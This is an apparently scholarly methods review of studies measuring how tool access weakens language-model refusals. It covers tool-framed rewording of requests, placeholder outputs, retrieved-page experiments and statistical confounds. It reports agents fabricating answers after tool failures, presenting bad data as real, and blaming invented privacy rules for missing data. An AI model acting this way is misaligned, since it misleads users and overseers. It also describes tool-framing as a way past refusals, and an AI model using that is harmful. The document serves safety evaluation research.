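Some of these cases don't show a model saying one thing while doing another. Cartagena and Teixeira score the text that follows the last tool call, so a model that looks up a record, sees that it is confidential and declines to share it counts towards the gap. They acknowledge this, but argue that the lookup is itself a violation. Blocking may add more cases. In a third of the runs, software denied forbidden calls and told the model so, and the reported rates pool these runs with the rest. If a model is denied a call and then writes that it cannot access the data, it may be reporting the denial, but a text-matching rule could count this as a refusal.

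Models also differ in how often they use tools. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of harmful runs, and the other models did so in 21 to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, it avoided forbidden calls in 24%, compared with 11 to 15% for the other models. Most of its apparent advantage therefore comes from using tools less.

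### Wording that changes with the tools

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* (ICML 2026) compares 1,040 pairs of prompts across 13 categories of harm. One prompt in each pair states the harmful request directly, and the other expresses it as a series of tool operations. Refusals fell from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

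Although a language model judged nearly all the pairs to have the same meaning, prompts with the same intent can still differ in ways that affect refusal. Breaking a request into ordinary-looking steps makes the harm less explicit, and could do so even in a chat without tools. The study found that fraud and discrimination were much easier to disguise this way than hate speech, where the harm lies in the text itself. This suggests that wording matters, so the fall in refusals is best read as the effect of the whole reframing.

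Tool availability and prompt wording also vary together in *Behavior Beyond Text*. The benchmark contains 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched groups of three: a chat prompt, an ordinary prompt with tools and a prompt with tools that adds pressure to comply. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the other two kinds name specific ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this confound when they interpret their activation-patching results, and it prevents them from attributing the remaining failures to the tools specifically.

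Their results with different system prompts are further evidence that wording has large effects. With tools available, Gemma 3 27B made an unsafe call on 25% of the requests it had refused in chat when the system prompt was neutral, and on 3% when the prompt stressed safety. For Mistral 7B, a prompt that encouraged tool use raised the figure from 25% to 49%.

Researchers can separate the effect of tools from the effect of prompt wording by testing two versions of a prompt, each with and without tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) does this for five proprietary multimodal models (models that take images as well as text), using a minimal and a structured prompt. Tools raised the refusal failure rate by 3.8 points with the minimal prompt and 4.2 points with the structured one. Changing only the prompt structure moved the rate by at most half a point.

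So tools can have an effect that doesn't depend on prompt structure, but here it is far smaller than the drops of 11 to 40 points in the ICML study. Controlling the wording may explain some of that difference. The models and requests also differ, so one figure shouldn't be subtracted from the other.

### Counting only the requests refused in chat

Gupta and colleagues' main result is that 10 to 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe call with tools. They call this percentage conditioned divergence, and they count only requests refused in chat so that a model's general tendency to refuse cannot affect the result. But because refusal is partly random, this selection can create a gap between chat and tool use even when tools have no effect.

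Suppose a model has a 75% chance of refusing any harmful request each time it is asked, with or without tools. Out of 1,000 requests, it refuses 750 in chat. When the experimenter sends those 750 again with tools, the model fails to refuse 25% of them, or about 188. A study that counts only these requests would report that a quarter of refusals do not carry over to tool use. It would leave out the 250 requests the model answered in chat, of which the model now refuses about 188, exactly cancelling the change. The gap in this example depends only on the model's overall refusal rate, so a model that refuses 95% of the time would show a gap of 5%.

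This is regression toward the mean, which also affects the filtered scheming scenarios in the previous section. Its size depends on how much the requests differ. If m is the average probability of refusal across requests and V is the variance of that probability, the share of refused requests that a second identical chat would fail to refuse is

(1 − m) − V/m.

When every request has the same probability of refusal, V is zero and the share is 1 − m, its maximum. If the model always refuses half of the requests and refuses each of the others with probability 0.5, m is still 0.75, but the share falls to about 17%. If it always refuses some requests and never refuses the rest, the share is zero.

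The table shows Gupta and colleagues' results for ordinary prompts with tools. The last column follows from the other three.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |
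| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |

Only Qwen's divergence of 52% is above the maximum that chance could produce in a second chat, which is 25% for a model that refuses 75% of requests. Llama's 23% is just below its maximum of 24%, and the other three are well below theirs. Tools may still have affected those four models, because the maximum unrealistically assumes that all requests are equally likely to be refused, and because failing to refuse in chat is a different outcome from making an unsafe call. Command R, for example, called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. Without a second chat run, it is unknown how much of the divergence is due to chance.

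Together, the last two columns show how well chat refusals predict a model's tool calls better than the conditioned figure does alone. Llama is half as likely to make an unsafe call when it refuses in chat, but Qwen's chance is only about 10 percentage points lower. Chat refusals are a weak guide to Qwen's actions. This could be because tools change its behaviour or because one chat answer is a noisy measure of its tendency to refuse.

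The simplest remedy is to run the chat arm twice, using the first run to select the requests and comparing the second with the tool run on those requests. In the invented example, the second chat run and the tool run would both fail to refuse 25% of the requests, so the difference would correctly be zero. Another option is to keep every request and compare the overall rates, preferably with several samples per request in each arm.

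The ICML study avoids this selection by comparing overall rates with McNemar's test, which counts changes in both directions. If the model refuses only the direct version in b pairs and only the tool version in c pairs, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). Random changes tend to make b and c equal, whereas conditioned divergence counts changes in only one direction.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often refusals change by chance. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures (which control how random the sampling is). A judge labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of prompts received more than one label over the five runs. A single repeat is less likely than this to differ, so most refusals are more stable than in the invented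 example, but they still vary enough to matter for a reported divergence of 10%.

### Borderline requests under greedy decoding

Greedy decoding, or temperature 0, makes the model choose the most likely token at every step, so in principle a repeated chat run would give the same answers. Even then, a difference between paired chat and tool runs might not come from access to tools, because adding tools also changes the prompt, and a small prompt change can change the response to a borderline request from refusal to compliance or back.

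For example, suppose a model with greedy decoding refuses 75 of 100 requests in chat. An irrelevant change to the prompt turns 8 refusals into compliant answers and 8 compliant answers into refusals. The refusal rate is still 75%, but the model now complies with 8 of the 75 requests it originally refused, or 11%. If the irrelevant change came with the tools, conditioned divergence would include that 11% as if the tools had caused it.

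Repeating an identical chat prompt cannot show how much a change in wording alone affects the outcome, so the baseline has to be a chat run with different wording. The rewording should keep the meaning and change the prompt about as much as adding the tools does. Several rewordings are better than one, because a single version could happen to favour refusal.

Greedy decoding also doesn't remove all variation between runs. At temperature 0, Larsen found that 5 to 12% of prompts received more than one label over five runs. Llama 3.1 8B produced the same text all five times for 73% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. The text probably varied because of small numerical differences in how the hardware processes batches of requests. The judge added some noise by labelling identical answers differently. Yu and colleagues used temperature 0, so an identical repeat of their runs would mostly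 have measured these effects. Gupta and colleagues do not state a temperature, so it is hard to say which baseline their results need.

### Showing the tools but asking for prose

A model with tools differs from a chatbot in at least two ways. Researchers show it that an action is available, and they usually ask it to act. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that Yu and colleagues' design cannot separate these two differences, because it has no condition in which the model is shown the tools but asked for an ordinary written answer.

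Their own experiment adds this condition. They take requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, and keep the text of each request the same while changing the surrounding instructions and tools in three steps. The first step adds a system prompt that describes the model as an agent but provides no tools. The second adds the tools but asks for an answer in prose. The third asks the model to act. They use three wordings of each instruction and eight samples for each wording, so the results depend much less on chance than those from a single pair of runs. These are the refusal rates.

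| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, prose requested | Action requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
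| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

The agent prompt alone had little effect. Making the tools visible lowered refusals by 9 to 57 points, and the request to act lowered them by a further 3 to 44. Making the tools visible caused almost all of the drop for Llama-3.1-70B, while the request to act caused most of it for Qwen3-32B. With only a chat arm and an action arm, researchers would have attributed both effects to "tools".

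The system prompt in the third column also includes an instruction to use tools instead of only describing the steps, which conflicts with the request for prose. When Rodríguez and colleagues removed that instruction, refusals were still 6 to 39 points lower than in chat.

This comparison keeps the requests the same, but the scoring rule changes at the step where refusals begin to fall. A judge reads the answers in the first two columns. In the last two, software checks whether the model called the function that carries out the harmful task. A model that refuses in writing but makes the call anyway would count as refusing under the first rule and complying under the second, which exaggerates the effect of the tools. If every run without the call counts as a refusal, a harmful written answer would also count as a refusal, which hides part of the effect. The net bias could be in either direction.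 A common rule would score every condition by whether the model specified the harmful action, in a tool call or in writing.

The best comparison also depends on the question. A test of whether tool availability matters should vary only the list of callable tools between arms and keep the wording of the request the same. A test of whether the form or position of an instruction matters should give both arms the same callable tools, as an affordance-matched control does.

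Both arms should also include harmless requests, because a chatbot may decline a task only because it has no way to do it. Rodríguez and colleagues count an answer that only mentions missing tools as a non-refusal, but some models decline without giving a reason. With the agent prompt and no tools, Llama-3.1-70B declined 78.5% of harmful requests without explanation, and also 60% of harmless ones. Some of the fall in its refusals once it had tools may therefore come from being able to do the task rather than from a change in how it responds to harm.

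## What do placeholder tool outputs show?

Giving a model tools changes what it can do, and it also changes the text in its context, because every tool call adds an output. Placeholder outputs, which keep the tool call but remove the informative content, can separate the effects of these two changes. If an agent with placeholders still refuses less often than the chatbot, the information in the tool outputs can't be the whole cause.

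This reasoning needs three arms: a chat without tools, an agent with placeholder outputs, and an agent with real ones. Comparing the chat arm with the real-output arm shows how much safety is lost. Without the chat arm, equal refusal rates in the two agent arms could mean that the content of the tool outputs has no effect, or that this agent was already as safe as the chatbot. The placeholder must also be uninformative without disturbing the model in other ways. None of the four main kinds that experimenters use fully meets this condition.

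| Placeholder | Example | What it keeps the same | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty output | A null value or a black image | The call and a status of "success" | Shortens the output and suggests there was nothing to find |
| Error message | A timeout notice | The call | Tells the model that the call failed, so it may retry or give up |
| Irrelevant output | A crop from the wrong part of an image | The call, the status, the format and the rough length | Adds other content, which may be puzzling |
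| Copy of the input | The original image again | The call, the status, the format and the topic | Repeats material the model has already seen |

Irrelevant outputs, such as the off-topic web pages used in retrieval experiments, look like normal results but can contain relevant information by accident. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tiny details in crowded images and let them zoom in on any region. GPT-5.4 answered 31% of the questions correctly with real crops and 24% with crops from random places. With random crops that never included the target, its accuracy fell to 10%, below the 14% it achieved without tools.

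### A zoom tool that does not zoom

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) used a copy of the input as its placeholder. The study gave 11 multimodal models 7,937 harmful requests with images, from the benchmarks MM-SafetyBench, VLSBench and HoliSafe. The models had no tools in one arm, and in the other they could zoom, extract text from the image, list the objects in it or run code, alternating repeatedly between reasoning and tool calls. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. The table shows refusal failure rates averaged over the three benchmarks.

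| Model | No tools | Tools | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 28.5% | 36.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.7% | 43.8% | 3.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 39.4% | 42.1% | 2.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% | 10.4 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% | 12.6 |
| AdaReasoner | 66.3% | 71.2% | 4.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 34.6% | 39.8% | 5.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% | 4.5 |
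| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 2.3 |

The mean rose from 32.3% to 38.0%, and every model's rate rose on every benchmark. The outcomes of individual requests changed in both directions. On HoliSafe, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 requests only when it had no tools and 96 only when it had them.

For several models, these paired counts don't match the published rates. The largest gaps are on VLSBench. Qwen3-VL's published failure rate there rose by 16.0 points, but its 324 lost refusals and 224 gained ones among 2,241 requests imply a rise of only 4.5 points. For Kimi-K2.6 on the same benchmark, the two figures are 16.8 and 6.9. Some counts imply a larger rise than the published rates do. AdaReasoner's published rate on MM-SafetyBench rose by 6.3 points, but its counts imply 11.8. If the counts are correct and cover every request, the mean rise over all models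 is about 5 points instead of 5.7. The direction is the same for every model either way.

The structured prompt is unlikely to have caused the rise, since tools raised failures by about 4 points with either prompt in the earlier two-by-two test. However, the tool arm's minimal prompt tells the model to "Use tools to answer", while the chat arm's version only says to answer questions about images. Each tool cell therefore combines available tools with an instruction to use them. Rodríguez and colleagues found that a request to act can lower refusals well below the level that showing the tools produces.

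To check whether their own scaffold caused the problem, Takehi and colleagues also tested Gemini-3-Flash Agentic Vision, a commercial system with built-in tools. It failed to refuse 48.2% of the requests, compared with 33.1% for Gemini-3-Flash, so the problem isn't confined to one research scaffold. But this comparison changes the whole system at once, and the researchers couldn't control its tools, so they can't tell how much of the 15-point rise is due to content and how much to structure.

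In the placeholder test, the agents had only the zoom tool. The ordinary version returns the requested region and a line of text confirming the call. The fake version returns the original image. Refusal failure averaged 34.0% with the ordinary zoom and 34.2% with the fake one. The paper concludes that the safety loss is more closely tied to invoking the tool than to the content it returns.

How much this shows depends on which models the two averages cover, which the paper's text does not specify. Over all 11 models, the mean failure rate without tools is 32.3%, so a rate of about 34% for the zoom-only agents would be a rise of less than 2 points, a third of the rise with all four tools. There would then be little effect for content and structure to explain in this experiment, and most of the original rise would depend on the other three tools. Leaving out AdaReasoner, a small model with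 by far the highest failure rates, lowers the mean without tools to 28.9%. The rise for the zoom-only agents would then be about 5 points, nearly as much as the 5.8-point rise for those ten models with all the tools. The same pair of averages could therefore come from a weak test or a fairly strong one. Chat failure rates for the same models would settle this, along with an equivalence test to show how large a difference the data can rule out.

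The fake zoom also has content, because it shows the model the harmful image a second time. An ordinary crop repeats part of that image too, so if seeing the image again weakens refusal, the effect would be present in both arms and comparing them would not reveal it. A harmless picture of the same size would be a better placeholder for testing this.

Even the ordinary crops may have given the models little new information. Chen and colleagues replaced crops with black images on V* Bench, an older test of visual search, and nine models still answered 76 to 87% of the questions correctly, compared with 92 to 97% with real crops. On VisualNeedle, where the answer depends on a detail too small to see at first, the same change lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 56% to 12%. A request for help with a crime shown in a photograph probably rarely depends on such a detail. If the real zoom added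 almost no information, swapping it for a copy would make no difference, and we could conclude little from that about tools that do return new information.

Text extraction and object listing put the picture's contents into words, and those words could affect refusal even if crops don't. The experiment also doesn't vary whether the model calls a tool. Both arms include a callable tool, an instruction to use it and the loop of calls, so any drop in refusals they share could come just from having a tool available. That alone was enough to lower refusals in Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment.

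### Counting the tool calls

Takehi and colleagues propose that the rise in failures is due to "context dilution", in which tool outputs accumulate until the harmful request is only a small part of what the model reads. As evidence, they take the requests that each model refused without tools and group the agent runs on those requests by number of tool calls. Refusal failure was close to zero in runs with no calls and rose steadily across runs with one, two, and three or more calls.

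The number of tool calls is a poor explanatory variable because the model determines it after reading the request. A model that is going to answer will usually inspect the image first, while one that refuses immediately doesn't need to call a tool. Anything that makes a request look acceptable can therefore lead to both more tool calls and fewer refusals.

For example, suppose a model gets 60 blatantly harmful requests and 40 ambiguous ones. It answers 2% of the blatant ones and 30% of the ambiguous ones, whatever the tools return. If it calls tools only for the ambiguous requests, the failure rate is 2% in runs without calls and 30% in runs with them, but forbidding the calls wouldn't change how often it answers either kind of request. Keeping only requests that the model refused in chat doesn't remove this confound, because some ambiguous ones will pass that filter.

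The number of calls also depends on what the tools return. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced every requested crop on V* Bench. Qwen3-VL-8B made 1.1 calls per question with real crops, 6.5 with random crops, 7.2 with visual noise and 4.5 with black images. Before trying again, it often wrote that the crop did not match its request. DeepEyes, a model trained to use zoom, made one call per question in every condition. A fake zoom could similarly prompt some models to call again, so tool use may differ between the two arms even when both have the same tool.

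In other experiments, more calls are associated with better behaviour. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents tools that sometimes failed and checked their answers against the truth. When a fault was permanent, agents that retried the same visibly failing call at most once fabricated an answer in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried at least three times. The agents that retried may have been the ones that noticed the fault, so this result doesn't show that forcing an agent to retry makes it honest. The same objection applies to the claim that extra calls make an agent unsafe.

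In a better test of dilution, the experimenter would set the amount of context. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) does this by padding agents' prompts. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate increased after 50,000 tokens of padding and was considerably higher at 200,000 than with none, while GPT-5's high rate did not fall. Padding differs from tool output, but these results are evidence against a general rule that longer contexts weaken refusal. A closer test would insert a randomly chosen number of neutral tool outputs before the model first responds.

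### Repeating the request

The other evidence for dilution is a re-injection experiment. Takehi and colleagues let the agent run until it produced a final answer. If it had called any tools, they discarded that answer, turned off tool calls and had the model respond to a new user message that repeated the original question and image. The message didn't mention safety. Refusal failures fell in every model, by 7.6% on average.

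The paper doesn't specify whether the 7.6% fall is relative or in percentage points. A relative fall would be about 3 points, or half of the loss from tools. A fall of 7.6 percentage points would take the rate from 38.0% to about 30.4%, which is lower than the rate without tools, so re-injection would do more than reverse the dilution.

Re-injection makes the request more salient, but it also changes several other things:

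- The model reads the request twice, which might increase refusals in an ordinary chat too.
- The last message comes from the user instead of a tool.
- The model can no longer call tools, so its only option is to write an answer.

The fake zoom also shows the model the original image again late in the run, but it did not reduce failures, so repeating the image alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. The repeated question, the user's turn and the loss of the tools remain possible explanations. Discarding the first answer shouldn't matter by itself, since the researchers discarded refusals as well as harmful answers.

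Three extra arms could distinguish these explanations. One would repeat the request in a chat without tools. Another would turn off the agent's tools and send a neutral message asking for a final answer. The third would repeat the request but leave the tools on.

The timing of an inserted message also needs a control. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) includes one, in which agents received the same warning about faulty tool results either when a monitor detected a fault or at a later result with no detected fault. One model completed 16 of 57 tasks with the well-timed warning, 17 with the mistimed one and 12 with none. For a second model, the figures were 17, 15 and 14. Any benefit therefore can't be credited to the timing. Sending the repeated request before the first tool call, instead of at the end, would be a similar check on re-injection.

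Takehi and colleagues also suggest that describing what the tools returned draws a model's attention away from safety. They looked at requests that a model refused both with and without tools, and classified how each final answer began. With tools, 52.3% of answers began by describing the image or the tool's findings, compared with about 19% without. Tools clearly changed how models wrote refusals, but because all of these answers were refusals, the comparison doesn't show that starting with a description makes a model more likely to comply.

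### How models react to empty and failed outputs

Research on tool failures shows that two outputs can contain equally little useful information and still have very different effects. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) required Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool and always returned an unusable result. It counted an answer as dishonest if the answer asserted a value that the result could not support, or gave a false reason for withholding one. The rates of dishonest answers below are for a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's output, with 86 items of each type.

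| Tool output | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | 0.0% |
| Cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Requested field missing | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Corrupted value | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

The server error and the timeout showed that the call had failed, while all the other outputs had a status of "ok". Kaynar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed only the output at a fixed point in a task. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit denial.

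Fabrication is a problem for placeholder experiments because the model may replace the content that the experimenter removed. For example, an agent might search for background on a harmful topic, receive an empty page and make up the details. If it then gave a harmful answer, the scaffold's structure would appear to be the only cause, even though the made-up details may have contributed.

An empty output can also make a model appear safer. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave four models harmless business requests and tools that returned empty or malformed data. The models presented the bad data as a real result in 56.6% of valid runs. With a neutral system prompt, they blamed a nonexistent safety or privacy rule in only 1 of 396 answers. With an added instruction to prioritise privacy and data security, they did so in 15 of 380, nine of which concerned medical records.

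That is only 4% of answers, but tools had an average effect of less than 6 points in the multimodal study. A judge who sees only the final answer could count an invented privacy rule as a refusal. The placeholder arm would then have fewer failures to refuse than the arm with real outputs, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the real content caused harm. Sending harmless requests through the same placeholders would show how often this happens.

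Some runs may also end without an answer. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 30.4% when it received random crops in place of the real ones, partly because it often used up its 12 permitted calls without answering. When they required an answer at that limit, accuracy recovered to 73.0%, so about 70% of the drop came from unfinished runs. Researchers running a refusal experiment have to decide how to score such runs. Counting them as refusals would make a placeholder that confuses the model appear to improve safety.

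Using several placeholders helps to identify these reactions. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) replaced image crops with the wrong region, noise or a partly masked version. The effect sizes varied, but the comparison between models came out the same way each time. A placeholder that is familiar from training may also disturb a model less than one it has never encountered. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026), models trained with a short text notice in place of each returned image did at least as well as models trained with the images, provided that testing matched training.

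Another option is to measure a tool output's effect before the model can react over many turns. Wang and colleagues froze a run just after a tool call, inserted either the real crop or a random one, and immediately measured the probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong one. For DeepEyes, this difference grew by 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, so the crop's content contributed little. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it grew by 0.20 after a real crop and hardly at all after a random one.

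The same method could measure refusal. An experimenter would freeze an agent's run at its first tool output, insert each kind of placeholder in turn, and sample many final answers with further tool calls disabled. This would keep the number of calls fixed and give every placeholder the same preceding text. It would capture only the immediate effect of the output, and disabling further calls would change what the agent can do, though equally in every condition.

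## Does the same retrieved text do more harm when a tool fetches it?

A matched text-only trace keeps the retrieved content but removes the tool call, the reverse of a placeholder output. If the pasted text raises harm as much as the agent run does, the tool adds no further harm.

Earlier comparisons couldn't answer this question because they changed the content and the tool together. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on their own and as agents that search Wikipedia or the web. Refusal rates fell for every model on all four benchmarks. With Llama 3.2, most of the fall appeared after the agent retrieved one document, and retrieving more made little difference. But the agents, unlike the plain models, were also told to search and summarise, and Yu and colleagues list those instructions as a possible cause.

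Retrieved text can weaken refusal without any tool call. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put five Wikipedia paragraphs into the prompt with each of 5,592 harmful questions. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and was still 7.9% when the paragraphs were safe. The study didn't test an agent, so it can't show whether fetching the same text with a tool would have raised the share further.

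### One page delivered in several ways

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) introduces AgentREVEAL, a framework that includes both arms. The researchers collected up to five relevant web pages for each of 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, 1,405 pages in total. GPT-4 rated each page's stance from 1 (opposes the harmful act) to 5 (provides what was requested). The researchers saved the pages, so every condition that uses a page delivers the same text.

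| Condition | What the model receives | When it calls the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The request alone | Never |
| Inline | The page as "reference information", then "Based on the above information" and the request | Never |
| Inline-Formatted | The same as Inline, with labels that mark the page as a tool output | Never |
| Agent | The page's address, "based on the content" and the request, then the page as a tool output | After reading the request |
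| DEFER | A message asking only for the page, then the page, then "Based on the content you just fetched" and the request | Before reading the request |

All conditions share a system prompt that asks for safe answers. Agent and DEFER add instructions to call the tool, then use the information to answer. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human annotators. The table shows the mean scores of eight open-weight models. The last column shows an extra condition in which the agent fetches an unrelated page.

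| Model | Control | Inline | DEFER | Agent | Agent, off-topic page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.94 | 2.83 | 2.81 | 3.22 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 3.03 | 3.18 | 3.45 | 2.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.68 | 2.59 | 2.82 | 3.07 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.92 | 2.70 | 2.43 | 2.64 | 1.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 1.36 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.74 | 1.70 |
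| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 2.10 | 1.78 | 2.05 | 1.78 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.67 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 1.80 | 2.47 | 2.44 | 2.66 | 1.72 |

### Splitting the rise

The mean score rises by 0.86 from Control to Agent. Pasting the page into the prompt produces 0.67 of that rise (78%), and the tool pathway adds the remaining 0.19. Most of the rise therefore comes from the text the models read, whereas the fake zoom result in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* pointed towards the tool call as the cause.

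The tool pathway doesn't add harm in every model. Inline scores slightly higher than Agent for Qwen2.5-32B, Granite and Llama. Llama's Agent score is hard to interpret because 47% of its final Agent outputs were bare tool calls instead of answers. Most of these were calls to fetch a page again, and the judge scored them along with the written answers. Leaving Llama out changes the split only slightly, to 0.72 for the text and 0.23 for the tool pathway.

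Both parts of the split include differences in wording. Inline presents the request as a question about a document but Control does not, so the 0.67 includes any effect of that framing. The 0.19 includes the effect of the extra instructions about using the tool.

The Inline-Formatted condition tests whether the page does more harm simply because it looks like a tool output. It averages 2.55 over the same eight models, compared with 2.70 for Agent in the matching runs. The tool-output labels may explain some of the gap between Inline and Agent, but Inline-Formatted still averages 0.15 less than Agent. Because the labels are only text in the user's message, this condition doesn't reproduce the separate role that a chat format gives to real tool outputs.

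The published confidence intervals also give reason to doubt the 0.67. For all four Qwen models, the difference between the mean Agent and Control scores lies above the 95% interval given for that difference. For Qwen2.5-3B, the difference is 1.28 and the interval runs from 0.69 to 1.05. The intervals for Agent against DEFER are consistent with the means, so the discrepancy probably comes from the Control scores. If the midpoints of the intervals are right, the average rise is about 0.64 instead of 0.86, and the tool pathway's 0.19 is 30% of that rise.

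### Off-topic pages as a placebo

As a placebo for the content, Nawal and colleagues paired requests with pages on other subjects (cash-machine malware, an illegal drug and a Linux security flaw). A check using GPT-4o confirmed that about 87% of the pairings were unrelated. The mean score with these pages was 1.72, which fills the last cell of a four-cell table.

| | No tool | Tool |
|---|---|---|
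| No relevant page | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Relevant page | 2.47 | 2.66 |

The interaction is 2.66 − 2.47 − 1.72 + 1.80 = 0.27. The tool pathway raises the score by 0.19 when the page is relevant and lowers it by 0.08 when it isn't, so it does no measurable harm here without relevant content. As in the invented example at the start, how the 0.86 rise divides between tool and text depends on which we add first. If we add the tool first, its share is −0.08 and the text's is 0.94.

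However, irrelevant content is not the absence of content. The 1.80 comes from runs with no page, and the 1.72 from runs with an irrelevant one. The missing condition is an off-topic page pasted into the prompt. If it scored x, the tool pathway's effect with off-topic pages would be 1.72 − x, and the interaction between relevance and the tool would be

0.19 − (1.72 − x) = x − 1.53.

This would be zero if off-topic text alone lowered the score from 1.80 to 1.53, because the tool would then add the same 0.19 whether or not the page was relevant.

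Such a fall is plausible. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five models without tools on 346 harmful questions. The questions came with no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless documents. Every model behaved most safely with the random documents, partly because the models more often declined for lack of information. The prompt told them to use only the documents provided. "Based on the content" in the Agent prompt could have a similar effect when the page is unrelated to the request.

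Both studies tested Gemma-3-12B. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, the share of harmful questions it answered correctly fell from 25.7% with no documents to 2.0% with random ones. In AgentREVEAL, its score fell from 2.02 to 1.36 with an off-topic page, which gives it an interaction of 0.88. The other seven models average 0.19, so a good part of the overall interaction may come from irrelevant text making Gemma safer.

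Irrelevant text doesn't always make models safer. In *When Refusals Fail*, Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% of harmful tasks without padding, and its refusal rate began to fall once the researchers added more than 5,000 random tokens. An off-topic page could therefore bias the comparison in either direction, depending on the model. The score of 1.72 is also somewhat uncertain, because another table in AgentREVEAL gives 1.80 as the average for the three off-topic subjects. Using 1.80, the interaction would be 0.19.

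The phrase "based on the content" does not appear in a second placebo. Six of the models first fetched a Wikipedia article about bicycles, then received the harmful request by itself in a new message. They averaged 1.74, close to their average of 1.80 in Control. This suggests that using a tool just before a harmful request doesn't by itself weaken refusal, at least when the tool call is unrelated to the request.

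### Fetching the page before or after the request

Agent and DEFER deliver the same page through the same tool, but the model sees the harmful request before fetching the page in Agent and after fetching it in DEFER. Agent scores higher than DEFER in every model except Granite, by 0.22 on average. DEFER's mean of 2.44 is close to Inline's 2.47, so using a tool doesn't raise the average score when the fetch comes before the request. Worse use of the page doesn't explain DEFER's lower scores, because the average accuracy of seven models on ordinary trivia questions rose from 68.5% with Agent to 85.0% with DEFER.

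Nawal and colleagues attribute the gap to "commitment bias", meaning that a model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request after it has acted on the request by fetching a page. They tested other explanations on six models, using the pages that most directly enable the harmful act.

| Sequence | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Agent | 2.95 |
| A harmless opening exchange, then Agent | 2.85 |
| DEFER | 2.66 |
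| DEFER with one trivia question before the request | 2.55 |
| DEFER with two trivia questions before the request | 2.53 |

DEFER adds a turn, which gives the model another chance to refuse, but the extra turn alone doesn't fully explain DEFER's effect. The harmless opening exchange also adds a turn, but it couples the fetch to the harmful request again. It lowers the score by 0.10, about a third of DEFER's effect, which leaves the score 0.19 higher than with DEFER. The direction of this difference varied by model. Re-coupling the fetch and the request raised harm significantly in four models and lowered it significantly in Granite.

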